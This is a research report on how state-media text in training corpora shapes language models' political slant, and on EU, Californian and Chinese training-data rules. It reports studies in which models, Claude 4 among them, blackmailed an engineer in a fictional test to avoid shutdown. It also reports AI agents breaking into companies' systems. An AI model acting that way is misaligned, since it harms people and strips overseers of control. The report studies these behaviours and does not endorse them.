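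Developers can point out that adding 1 per cent of chosen text worked much better than removing the 9 per cent of documents that mentioned AI. A developer doesn't have to control what the public writes if it can outweigh it, and it can do this late in training. When the researchers added good examples only during the final 1 per cent of base-model training, the post-trained model made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent when they had added them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

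An outsider would find it hard to match that dose. One per cent of this small corpus is about 5 billion tokens on a single theme. The English Pravda pages that DFRLab counted make up at most 0.002 per cent of a Common Crawl release, a share at least 500 times smaller. Documents containing Chinese state-coordinated text do exceed 1 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, but they cover many subjects and most contain only a passage of such text.

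The experiment may understate how much developers can change through later training. The safety examples in its post-training dealt mostly with users asking for dangerous or offensive material, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking. Training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap. The models were also too small to carry out such actions, so the test measured only which options they chose from a list.

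### The developer's country and the user's language

Comparing finished models provides a different kind of evidence. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, published in a journal in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the person described. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is, because the first prompt is only a request for information.

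The assessments varied with the developer's region. Chinese models asked in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders than American models asked in English, and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The title attributes this to the models' creators, but a Chinese company probably also trains on more Chinese text, so comparing companies in different countries cannot separate the developer's choices from the text available to it.

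American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values when asked in English. Their developers draw on much the same English web, so this difference probably comes from what each developer did with it. But the same model also gave different assessments in different languages. Unless its developer deliberately taught it different politics in each language, the text in those languages is the likelier cause.

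Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find the stage at which national bias appears. They compared seven base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. The models read short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one country shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' names so that each country played both roles.

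The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The base model was close to neutral about China, with a score of −0.15, and the chat version scored +2.91. These scores are logarithms of odds, and

$$e^{2.91} \approx 18$$

so the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it.

Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their makers' side, which for the Western models meant away from China. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Seven models are a small sample, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Among the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

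The study makes a good case that Alibaba's post-training mattered, but its title goes too far. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have a preference that this kind of question does not reveal. Post-training also relies on data, and the companies have not disclosed enough about theirs to show whether Alibaba intended the result or picked up someone else's slant along with their examples. The study's incidents also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects on which Chinese state media have the most to say.

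### What happened when a developer found the problem

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude had mostly learned this behaviour before post-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations in which the model acts by itself with software tools, such as an email account. The researchers think that in those situations Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about AI characters, much of which is science fiction.

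One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had another name. The researchers also trained a base model on new stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced harmful behaviour even though the stories did not mention blackmail. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

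This supports the main finding of Tice and colleagues in a commercial developer's own models. Outside text affected what a model did, and Anthropic countered it with a comparatively small amount of its own text. But Anthropic could do so only after an audit had revealed the behaviour. Its first remedy, training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a similar temptation, reduced harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3 per cent.

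A good score on the blackmail test could be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Training Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice carried over best to new situations. This method matched the best results from training on the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

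In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) is less confident than these results might suggest. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, a developer may correct a slant in the model's answers to the questions it tests but not in its other answers.

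Evidence also suggests that earlier text affects what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using documents that discussed a developer's rules. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed. The developer's side supplied all the text in this experiment, but the result suggests that the effect of fine-tuning examples depends on earlier training, and that outside text could change how a model interprets them.

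Developers also cannot count on removing an unwanted trait by deleting the examples that display it. Google DeepMind's paper *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering fine-tuning data this way often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examined included blackmail in the same fictional test.

### Why some influence lasts and some does not

Part of the disagreement between these experiments comes from when the text enters training. Text added late tends to have more effect relative to its quantity, as Tice and colleagues found with good examples. Late timing probably also exaggerated the effect of Chinese state media in the Llama experiment. Only developers can choose when a text enters training, and many save what they consider their best documents for the end of pretraining. A publisher whose pages pass the quality filters may therefore have more influence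 than its share of the corpus suggests.

Graf and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of a planted brand preference survived fine-tuning in their largest model. Tice and colleagues used models five times as large, and about 70 per cent of the added text's effect remained. The amount and kind of text are likelier reasons for the difference than model size. Graf and colleagues added a tiny number of short exchanges about companies, while Tice and colleagues added millions of documents that explained why an AI system acted as it did. Tice and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size. Nobody outside the large companies has been able to test whether that influence grows or shrinks at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

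Language probably makes a larger difference, since the effect in the Llama experiment weakened when the fine-tuning was also in Chinese. Such differences may begin in pretraining, because all seven of Bladon and Bent's base models became somewhat more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, before any post-training. The evidence is weak, because one of the seven hardly responded to the format, and the researchers had Claude translate the questions in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. Developers probably do the least post-training in languages such as Turkmen, where state media supply an unusually large share of the text.

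The most important difference may be whether the developer was looking for the problem. Kutasov and colleagues had a test for blackmail and kept changing the training until the score improved. In most experiments where outside text had a lasting effect, the post-training was general-purpose and didn't target that effect. These experiments therefore don't show that a determined developer would fail to remove it.

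No published experiment has trained a model on a large amount of state media and then tried to remove the slant with further training. Waight and colleagues' latest tests show that current commercial models still describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers tried to correct this and failed or never tried.

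## Laws that make developers describe their training data: the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publicly describe their training data. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for authors, consumers and people whose personal data ends up in a corpus, so any disclosure of a foreign government's text would be largely incidental.

### What the AI Act makes developers publish

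Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini qualify. Developers of general-purpose models, including free, open ones, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

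The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that developers have to fill in and the reasons for it. The first reason is copyright, but the Commission also wants to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, and help researchers study the model's limitations. Knowing how much of the training data came from state media would help both groups. How much a developer has to disclose depends on where it got the text.

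| Source of the text | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets, including releases of Common Crawl | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has any such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Their names if these are already public, otherwise a general description |
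| The developer's own crawling | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of web domains |
| Users of the developer's products | Which products the data came from |
| Text that AI models wrote | Which models wrote it |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is

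$$0.03 \times 10 \text{ trillion} = 300 \text{ billion tokens}$$

and a smaller collection can go unnamed. Tice and colleagues changed how their models behaved with added text that came to about 1 per cent of the corpus, so a dataset could stay under the threshold and still matter.

Developers don't have to give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Open Future, which had drafted a blueprint for the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the EU's AI Office replaced the precise figures it had proposed with these broad ranges. Developers may also leave out pages that a chatbot looks up when someone asks a question, unless the model learns from them. Even a perfect summary would therefore miss most of what researchers have found about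 the Pravda network and Clock Tower X.

### The list of web domains

The template's most specific requirement is that a developer rank the domains it crawled, such as example.com, by how much content it took from each, and list the top 10 per cent. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Two weeks after the template appeared, Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether developers should rank text, images and video together or separately.

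Suppose a developer crawls a million domains, 5,000 of which carry copies of Chinese state articles. If those sites are of typical size, about 500 of them will appear on a list of 100,000 names, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. A patient researcher could download the listed sites and search for the wording of state articles, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, but the other 4,500 copying sites would not be on the list.

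The rule covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. If the same pages came from Common Crawl, the developer names Common Crawl and lists no domains. This could be better for researchers, because anyone can download Common Crawl and search all of it. But the archive changes with every release, so they need to know which releases the developer used. The Commission gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset, which suggests developers should identify each snapshot.

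### How the copyright duty can favour state media

Article 53 also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright holders can forbid the use of their work for text and data mining, and developers must detect and respect these refusals. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company takes steps to apply publishers' robots.txt instructions for GPTBot to public web datasets too. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot may therefore disappear from both OpenAI's own crawl and the Common Crawl text that OpenAI trains on.

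Journalists have good reason to want this right. But developers don't have to replace the reporting they leave out, and state-controlled outlets have withdrawn from web crawls far less than independent ones have. The Act's firmest rule about what to exclude from a training corpus may therefore increase state media's share of what remains.

### Duties that only the regulator can check

Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. An annex to the Act requires this documentation to include where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and what the developer did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. A developer that had searched its corpus for copied state articles would presumably record the search in this documentation, which the public can't read. Developers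 of free, open models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose a systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks "including their sources", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Those sources could include training data, but the Act doesn't specify this.

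A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting

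Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include false content and harm to democratic processes. The Code lists filtering and cleaning training data among the ways to reduce a risk.

Article 10 is the part of the Act that comes closest to regulating the content of training data. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams. Their developers must examine where the data came from, look for biases that could harm people's rights, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty to look for gaps is unusual because it covers missing text, the part of upstream influence that doesn't show up in a count of documents.

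But a chatbot that answers questions about Chinese politics is not a high-risk system merely because its answers are slanted. A system intended to influence how people vote is on the high-risk list, but few developers would describe their product that way. Even for listed systems, it is uncertain how far Article 10 covers the pretraining corpus of a model that someone else built. Article 10 also does not apply yet. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

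### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, have the model taken off the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has said it prefers to start with technical discussions.

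The AI Office sent out formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The best-known investigation is about AI agents, not training data. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office is examining OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents broke into other companies' systems, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this.

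Developers have been slow to publish the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They could assess only five documents, including one that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has continued the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures for early August. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one, and reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

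The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 checks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI get C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias gets A+ for both on its newest models, and the Swiss developers of Apertus get A and A+. The comparison is slightly unfair to large developers, because small ones with open data have less to list and hide. The grades measure how completely a developer filled in the form, not how balanced its data is.

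### What an outsider can learn from three summaries

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. The table compares them with OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market from | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | November 2025 |
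| Date of the summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Public web dataset named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Common Crawl releases identified | None | None | None |
| Answer to the question about domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, such as maths and document-sharing sites, and endings such as .com | Sectors, such as education, government and law |
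| Individual domains listed | None | None | None |

Developers must publish a summary by the time they release the model, so Google's was more than seven months late.

An outsider can infer from the first two summaries that the raw data probably contained state-scripted text, because researchers have found such text in corpora made from Common Crawl. The summaries don't show how much of it got through the developer's filters. "Government resources" could mean the website of the Dutch parliament or that of China's cabinet. Copies of state-scripted text on a machine manufacturer's site would fall under no heading. The phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used still gives better evidence of whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra learned from Chinese state media.

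Some of the answers are odd or incomplete. OpenAI says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so its data probably includes pages that somebody else collected. The domain field in a summary for NVIDIA's Nemotron models is blank. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawls and that most of those using Common Crawl had not identified the version.

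The Commission's template calls for domain names, so a description of the kinds of site is not enough. Developers can fairly point out that the Act protects trade secrets and calls for a summary in plain language. They may also worry that a full list would help competitors or invite lawsuits from every publisher on it. The Commission weighed those interests when it wrote the template. On this point the law seems adequate and compliance poor. However, the template excludes Common Crawl from the domain list, a flaw that better compliance would not fix.

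OpenAI says in its summary that it used the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. A developer can evidently filter its training data with a government's list of sites and disclose that it did so, but none of the three summaries mentions a similar filter for state media.

### California's shorter form

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post documentation about their training data on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a federal court, which described the main duty as providing a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the topics include the sources of the data, when the developer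 collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

The law also requires developers to disclose who owns the datasets, whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why. An honest explanation of those changes could reveal a filter for propaganda. But AB 2013 doesn't require anything like the European list of domains, and a developer could probably describe billions of web pages as "publicly available internet data". The European summaries are therefore the better test of what these laws can uncover. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with the California law.

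Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes valuable property without compensation, and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that he found only that xAI had failed to show it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

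X.AI appealed in May and told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products. CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of 2026.

The appeal matters for political influence because it may settle how much a state can make developers disclose. American courts are more lenient towards laws that make sellers state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. A dataset's name is such a fact, but the share of a corpus that is "propaganda" is not, and even the share that is "state-controlled" depends on a judgement about each outlet's independence. A law requiring developers to report such shares would have little chance if xAI wins on speech grounds, and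 would be harder to defend than AB 2013 even if California wins.

### Following one state article through both laws

Suppose the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party scripts an article praising a new policy, and newspapers print it. Thousands of ordinary websites, including a machine manufacturer's, copy passages from it. Common Crawl saves the copies in its web archive. An American developer then trains a powerful model on a recent release of the archive and offers a chatbot in Germany and California.

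| Who | Duties about training data under the AI Act | Duties under AB 2013 | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Publicity Department | None | None | Nothing |
| The manufacturer | None | None | Nothing, because its page came through Common Crawl |
| Common Crawl | None, since it offers no model | None | The archive's name, from the developer |
| The developer | Public summary, copyright policy, technical documentation, systemic-risk duties | A high-level summary of its datasets | That it used Common Crawl, and roughly what kinds of text it trained on |

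If the developer had crawled the manufacturer's site itself, the domain would appear on the European list, provided the site was large enough, but the list still wouldn't show whose words were on the page. Waight and colleagues found that blocking government and news domains would also miss most of the copies.

Under European law, the newspapers that printed the script could, as copyright holders, forbid developers to use their articles, and the AI Act would require developers to respect the refusal. A government that wants models to learn its text will not use this right. The law gives publishers this control over training without placing any obligations on them in return.

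In the European Union, anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and a company that builds on the model can complain that the developer gave it inadequate documentation. The AI Office can then demand the full records. In California, the attorney general can sue the developer, probably under the state's general law against unfair business practices, because AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

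A developer that names the right releases of Common Crawl and describes its filters truthfully has met its disclosure duties under both laws, however many copies of the Publicity Department's text the model learned from. When the AI Office supervises the European summaries, it will not check whether a developer used specific content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares such policies to nutrition labels and argues that they often fall short of their aims. A label listing "web text" would be accurate here, but readers would not learn from it that the Publicity Department had written some of that text.

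None of the remedies applies to the Publicity Department. If the department had hired an American company to spread the article in the United States, the law on foreign agents would have required disclosure, but the department only sent a script to newspapers in its own country.

### The case for one answerable party

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that the AI Office can test the finished model instead of tracing the article. It could compare answers about Chinese politics across languages, as Waight and colleagues did. If it found a serious slant, it could treat this as a systemic risk and order the developer to reduce it, without having to prove which of several thousand websites had caused the slant. The developer might filter the corpus, buy more journalism or change its post-training.

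The Act's text gives this reading some support. A systemic risk can arise from foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and one of the Act's recitals, which courts use to interpret it, mentions democratic processes. Article 55 covers the sources of a risk as well as the risk itself. The Code's section on manipulation deals with influence that people can't detect, and someone who asks a chatbot about a Party congress can't tell whether the answer follows a script from the Publicity Department.

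In practice, if the law spread responsibility among the ministry, the newspapers, the copying sites, the archive and the developer, each could blame the others. A developer can also do a lot alone, as Anthropic showed with the blackmail problem.

The legal reading has weak points, though. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a small Llama model also became more favourable to China after training on scripted news. The Code's definition of manipulation fits a person who uses a model to deceive a population better than it fits a model whose training data made it favour one side. The effect must also be significant for the EU. A pro-government slant in Hungarian during a Hungarian election might qualify, but one in Turkmen almost certainly would not, no matter how much of the Turkmen text comes from state media.

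An order to correct the slant would also require the AI Office to decide what an unslanted answer looks like. It could rely on evidence for a factual question, such as whether censors removed reports of a massacre. But if it decided how favourably a model should describe a foreign government, it would be setting political content itself, and few Europeans would want that from a body that can fine the developer.

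The systemic-risk route therefore looks most promising for addressing large, demonstrable effects on European elections and public debate. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit, several other named risks to cover and an investigation into AI agents that hacked real companies, so it is unlikely to prioritize a slant in the answers to Chinese-language questions.

### European rules that act on the sources

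The EU does have laws that apply to publishers and platforms. The most forceful is its ban on Russian state media. In March 2022 the Council of the EU barred anyone in the EU from broadcasting RT or Sputnik, or helping others to do so, through cable, satellite, internet providers or video platforms. It later added other outlets, including RIA Novosti. RT's French branch challenged the ban and lost in the EU's General Court in July 2022.

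The ban can apply to text beyond an outlet's own website. Soon after it took effect, the Commission told Google that search engines had to remove the outlets from their results and that platforms had to delete users' posts reproducing their content. The ban therefore covers more than a list of blocked domains would, and in principle it would cover some of the Pravda network's copying.

The ban probably does not cover training, because it concerns getting content to an audience and people do not read a training corpus. It would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that displayed an RT article it had looked up, and perhaps to one that recited the article from memory. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that expressed RT's view of the war, learned in training, in new wording, because the ban covers an outlet's content.

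The sanctions did not keep RT out of training text. The RT article that DFRLab recovered from a Llama model appeared ten months after the ban, and Common Crawl, an American archive, still saved it. A developer could use the EU's list of banned outlets as a filter, much as OpenAI uses the American list of piracy markets. The sanctions do not clearly require this, and the filter would not remove Xinhua, because the list targets outlets linked to Russia's war.

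The Digital Services Act goes further in one respect, because it applies to the sites where copies spread. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and take steps to reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. If a platform removes a network of fake accounts, their posts are also less likely to end up in a training corpus later. But platforms don't have to consider how their posts affect AI models trained on them, and a developer can obtain a post under licence before anyone removes it.

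The manufacturer in the example is not a platform. The company that hosts its site must respond when someone reports illegal content, but praise for a Chinese policy is legal. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a very large platform or search engine builds a model into its service. The AI Act's recitals then allow the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act to count towards its duties for the model, unless the model brings significant new risks. That assessment concerns the answers users see, while the AI Act covers the training data. The Digital Services Act's rules on data access may be more useful for studying upstream influence, because they let approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. They could use it to trace, for example, how state-scripted text spreads on X before xAI trains on it.

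The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in most respects since August 2025, acts at an even earlier stage, on the media themselves. News outlets in the EU must publish who owns them and how much advertising money they receive from public bodies, including those of foreign governments. Each EU country must keep a database of media ownership. Governments must distribute their advertising by open and fair criteria and protect the editorial independence of public broadcasters. National regulators can coordinate their response to outlets based outside the EU that threaten public security.

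If these rules work, they could change the text future models are trained on, even though they don't mention AI. A government that can't reward friendly newspapers with advertising has less influence over what they print, and an independent public broadcaster publishes different text from one the government controls. The effect would be greatest in languages spoken mainly in one EU country, such as Hungarian, where a few large owners can publish much of the news.

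Developers could also use the ownership databases to label the sources in a corpus or give more weight to independent ones, though no European law requires them to. The databases cover outlets in the EU, so they omit the Chinese newspapers, and a newspaper's ownership record does not cover passages that other sites have copied from it.

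## Governments that set political requirements for models: China and the United States

Chinese rules specify which political views a training corpus may contain and how developers should check it. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 have no such requirement. The US government has no such rule about the corpus either, but since July 2025 it has set political conditions for the models it buys.

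### What China requires of training data

China's basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government agencies issued together in 2023 and which took effect on 15 August that year. The rules apply to "providers", meaning anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Unlike in EU law, the term covers deployers as well as developers.

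Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Article 7, which covers training data, requires lawful sources and effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, but it does not mention socialist values.

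A national standard known as GB/T 45654-2025 extends the political requirements to the data. This is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025. A developer that wants to train on a website has to take three steps:

1. Before collecting anything, it checks a random sample from the site. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from the site.
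2. After collecting the text, it checks another sample. If more than 5 per cent is prohibited, it may not train on text from that site.
3. It filters whatever remains, using keywords, classification software or human spot checks, to remove the prohibited content.

"Illegal and unhealthy" information mainly covers 29 risks in four groups. The first group, violations of the core socialist values, includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as defamation. A European regulator would find most of this list familiar, except for harm to the national image.

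The 5 per cent limit can exclude far more than the prohibited text. Suppose a Hong Kong newspaper's site has 1,000 articles, and a developer judges that 60 of them harm China's image. That is 6 per cent, so the developer cannot use the other 940 articles either. But the standard also counts an open training dataset as a single source. If the same 1,000 articles were part of a large open dataset that was under the limit as a whole, the developer would have to filter out only the 60.

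The standard sets no corresponding limit on state media. It requires several sources for each language, but several newspapers printing the same scripts would seem to satisfy that. A developer that uses foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. A corpus with no foreign data also passes the assessment.

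### What China requires of the answers

Filtering can't remove everything. An appendix to the standard suggests checking at least a tenth of the filtered data with software and expecting 98 per cent to pass. A corpus of a billion documents could pass that check and still contain

$$0.02 \times 1 \text{ billion} = 20 \text{ million}$$

prohibited documents. So the standard also tests what the finished model writes. The table separates the main text from the appendix, which is officially only "for reference".

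| What assessors check | Figure | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content in each source | At most 5% | Main text |
| Filtered data that passes a check | At least 96% by hand (4,000 items or more), at least 98% by software | Appendix |
| List of keywords for finding risky text | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Appendix |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Appendix |
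| Answers free of all 31 risks (the 29 plus inaccuracy and unreliability) | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Appendix |

The questions that a model should answer (last row) include some about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The model has to answer most of these questions, and its answers have to be acceptable. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

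It is uncertain how binding these requirements are. The standard's catalogue entry, under its official English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), lists it as "recommended". But the Interim Measures require any service that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. The standard is meant to support registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, counts 611 registered services and 306 registered apps by November 2025.

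CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry, so large companies probably thought they could meet its figures.

A companion standard covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET's translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that the standard's concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET had not found a public copy of the final version when it published the translation.

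### How Chinese models answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain them. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that the developer matters more than the language of the question. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

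In a more recent test with the same questions, the company Interpretic AI found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave censored answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions when asked in Chinese, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on anoni.net. Another AI model, which Interpretic did not name, judged the answers. Interpretic also distributes an uncensored version of Qwen, which gives it a reason to make the original look bad.

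Chinese models no longer censor mainly by refusing to answer. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked current models hundreds of questions in several languages for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. One would expect this from a standard that penalises refusals, although Ozerov did not test that explanation. Some Chinese models also criticised Beijing. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

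The effect extends to questions about other countries. In CEIAS's experiment, models sometimes answered questions about human rights, opposition or minorities abroad by reciting official Chinese positions. The Chinese model Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers never mentioned the country in the question. The officials who wrote rules to protect China's image probably didn't intend chatbots to bring up China in answers about other countries.

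### Rules on data or rules on answers?

A Chinese model's slanted answer could come from its training data, from post-training or from filters on the finished service. According to the anoni.net article, neither of the two company studies it covers separates the effects of training data from those of alignment.

Many models can accurately describe subjects they sometimes refuse to discuss, which is the best clue to what their training data contains. In the clearest example, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model must have learned about the Tiananmen protests in training, so its developer can't have removed every account from the corpus. GLM-Z1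 came out before the standard took effect, but GLM-5.3 Flash's answer about human rights suggests that such text still reaches newer models, at least in English.

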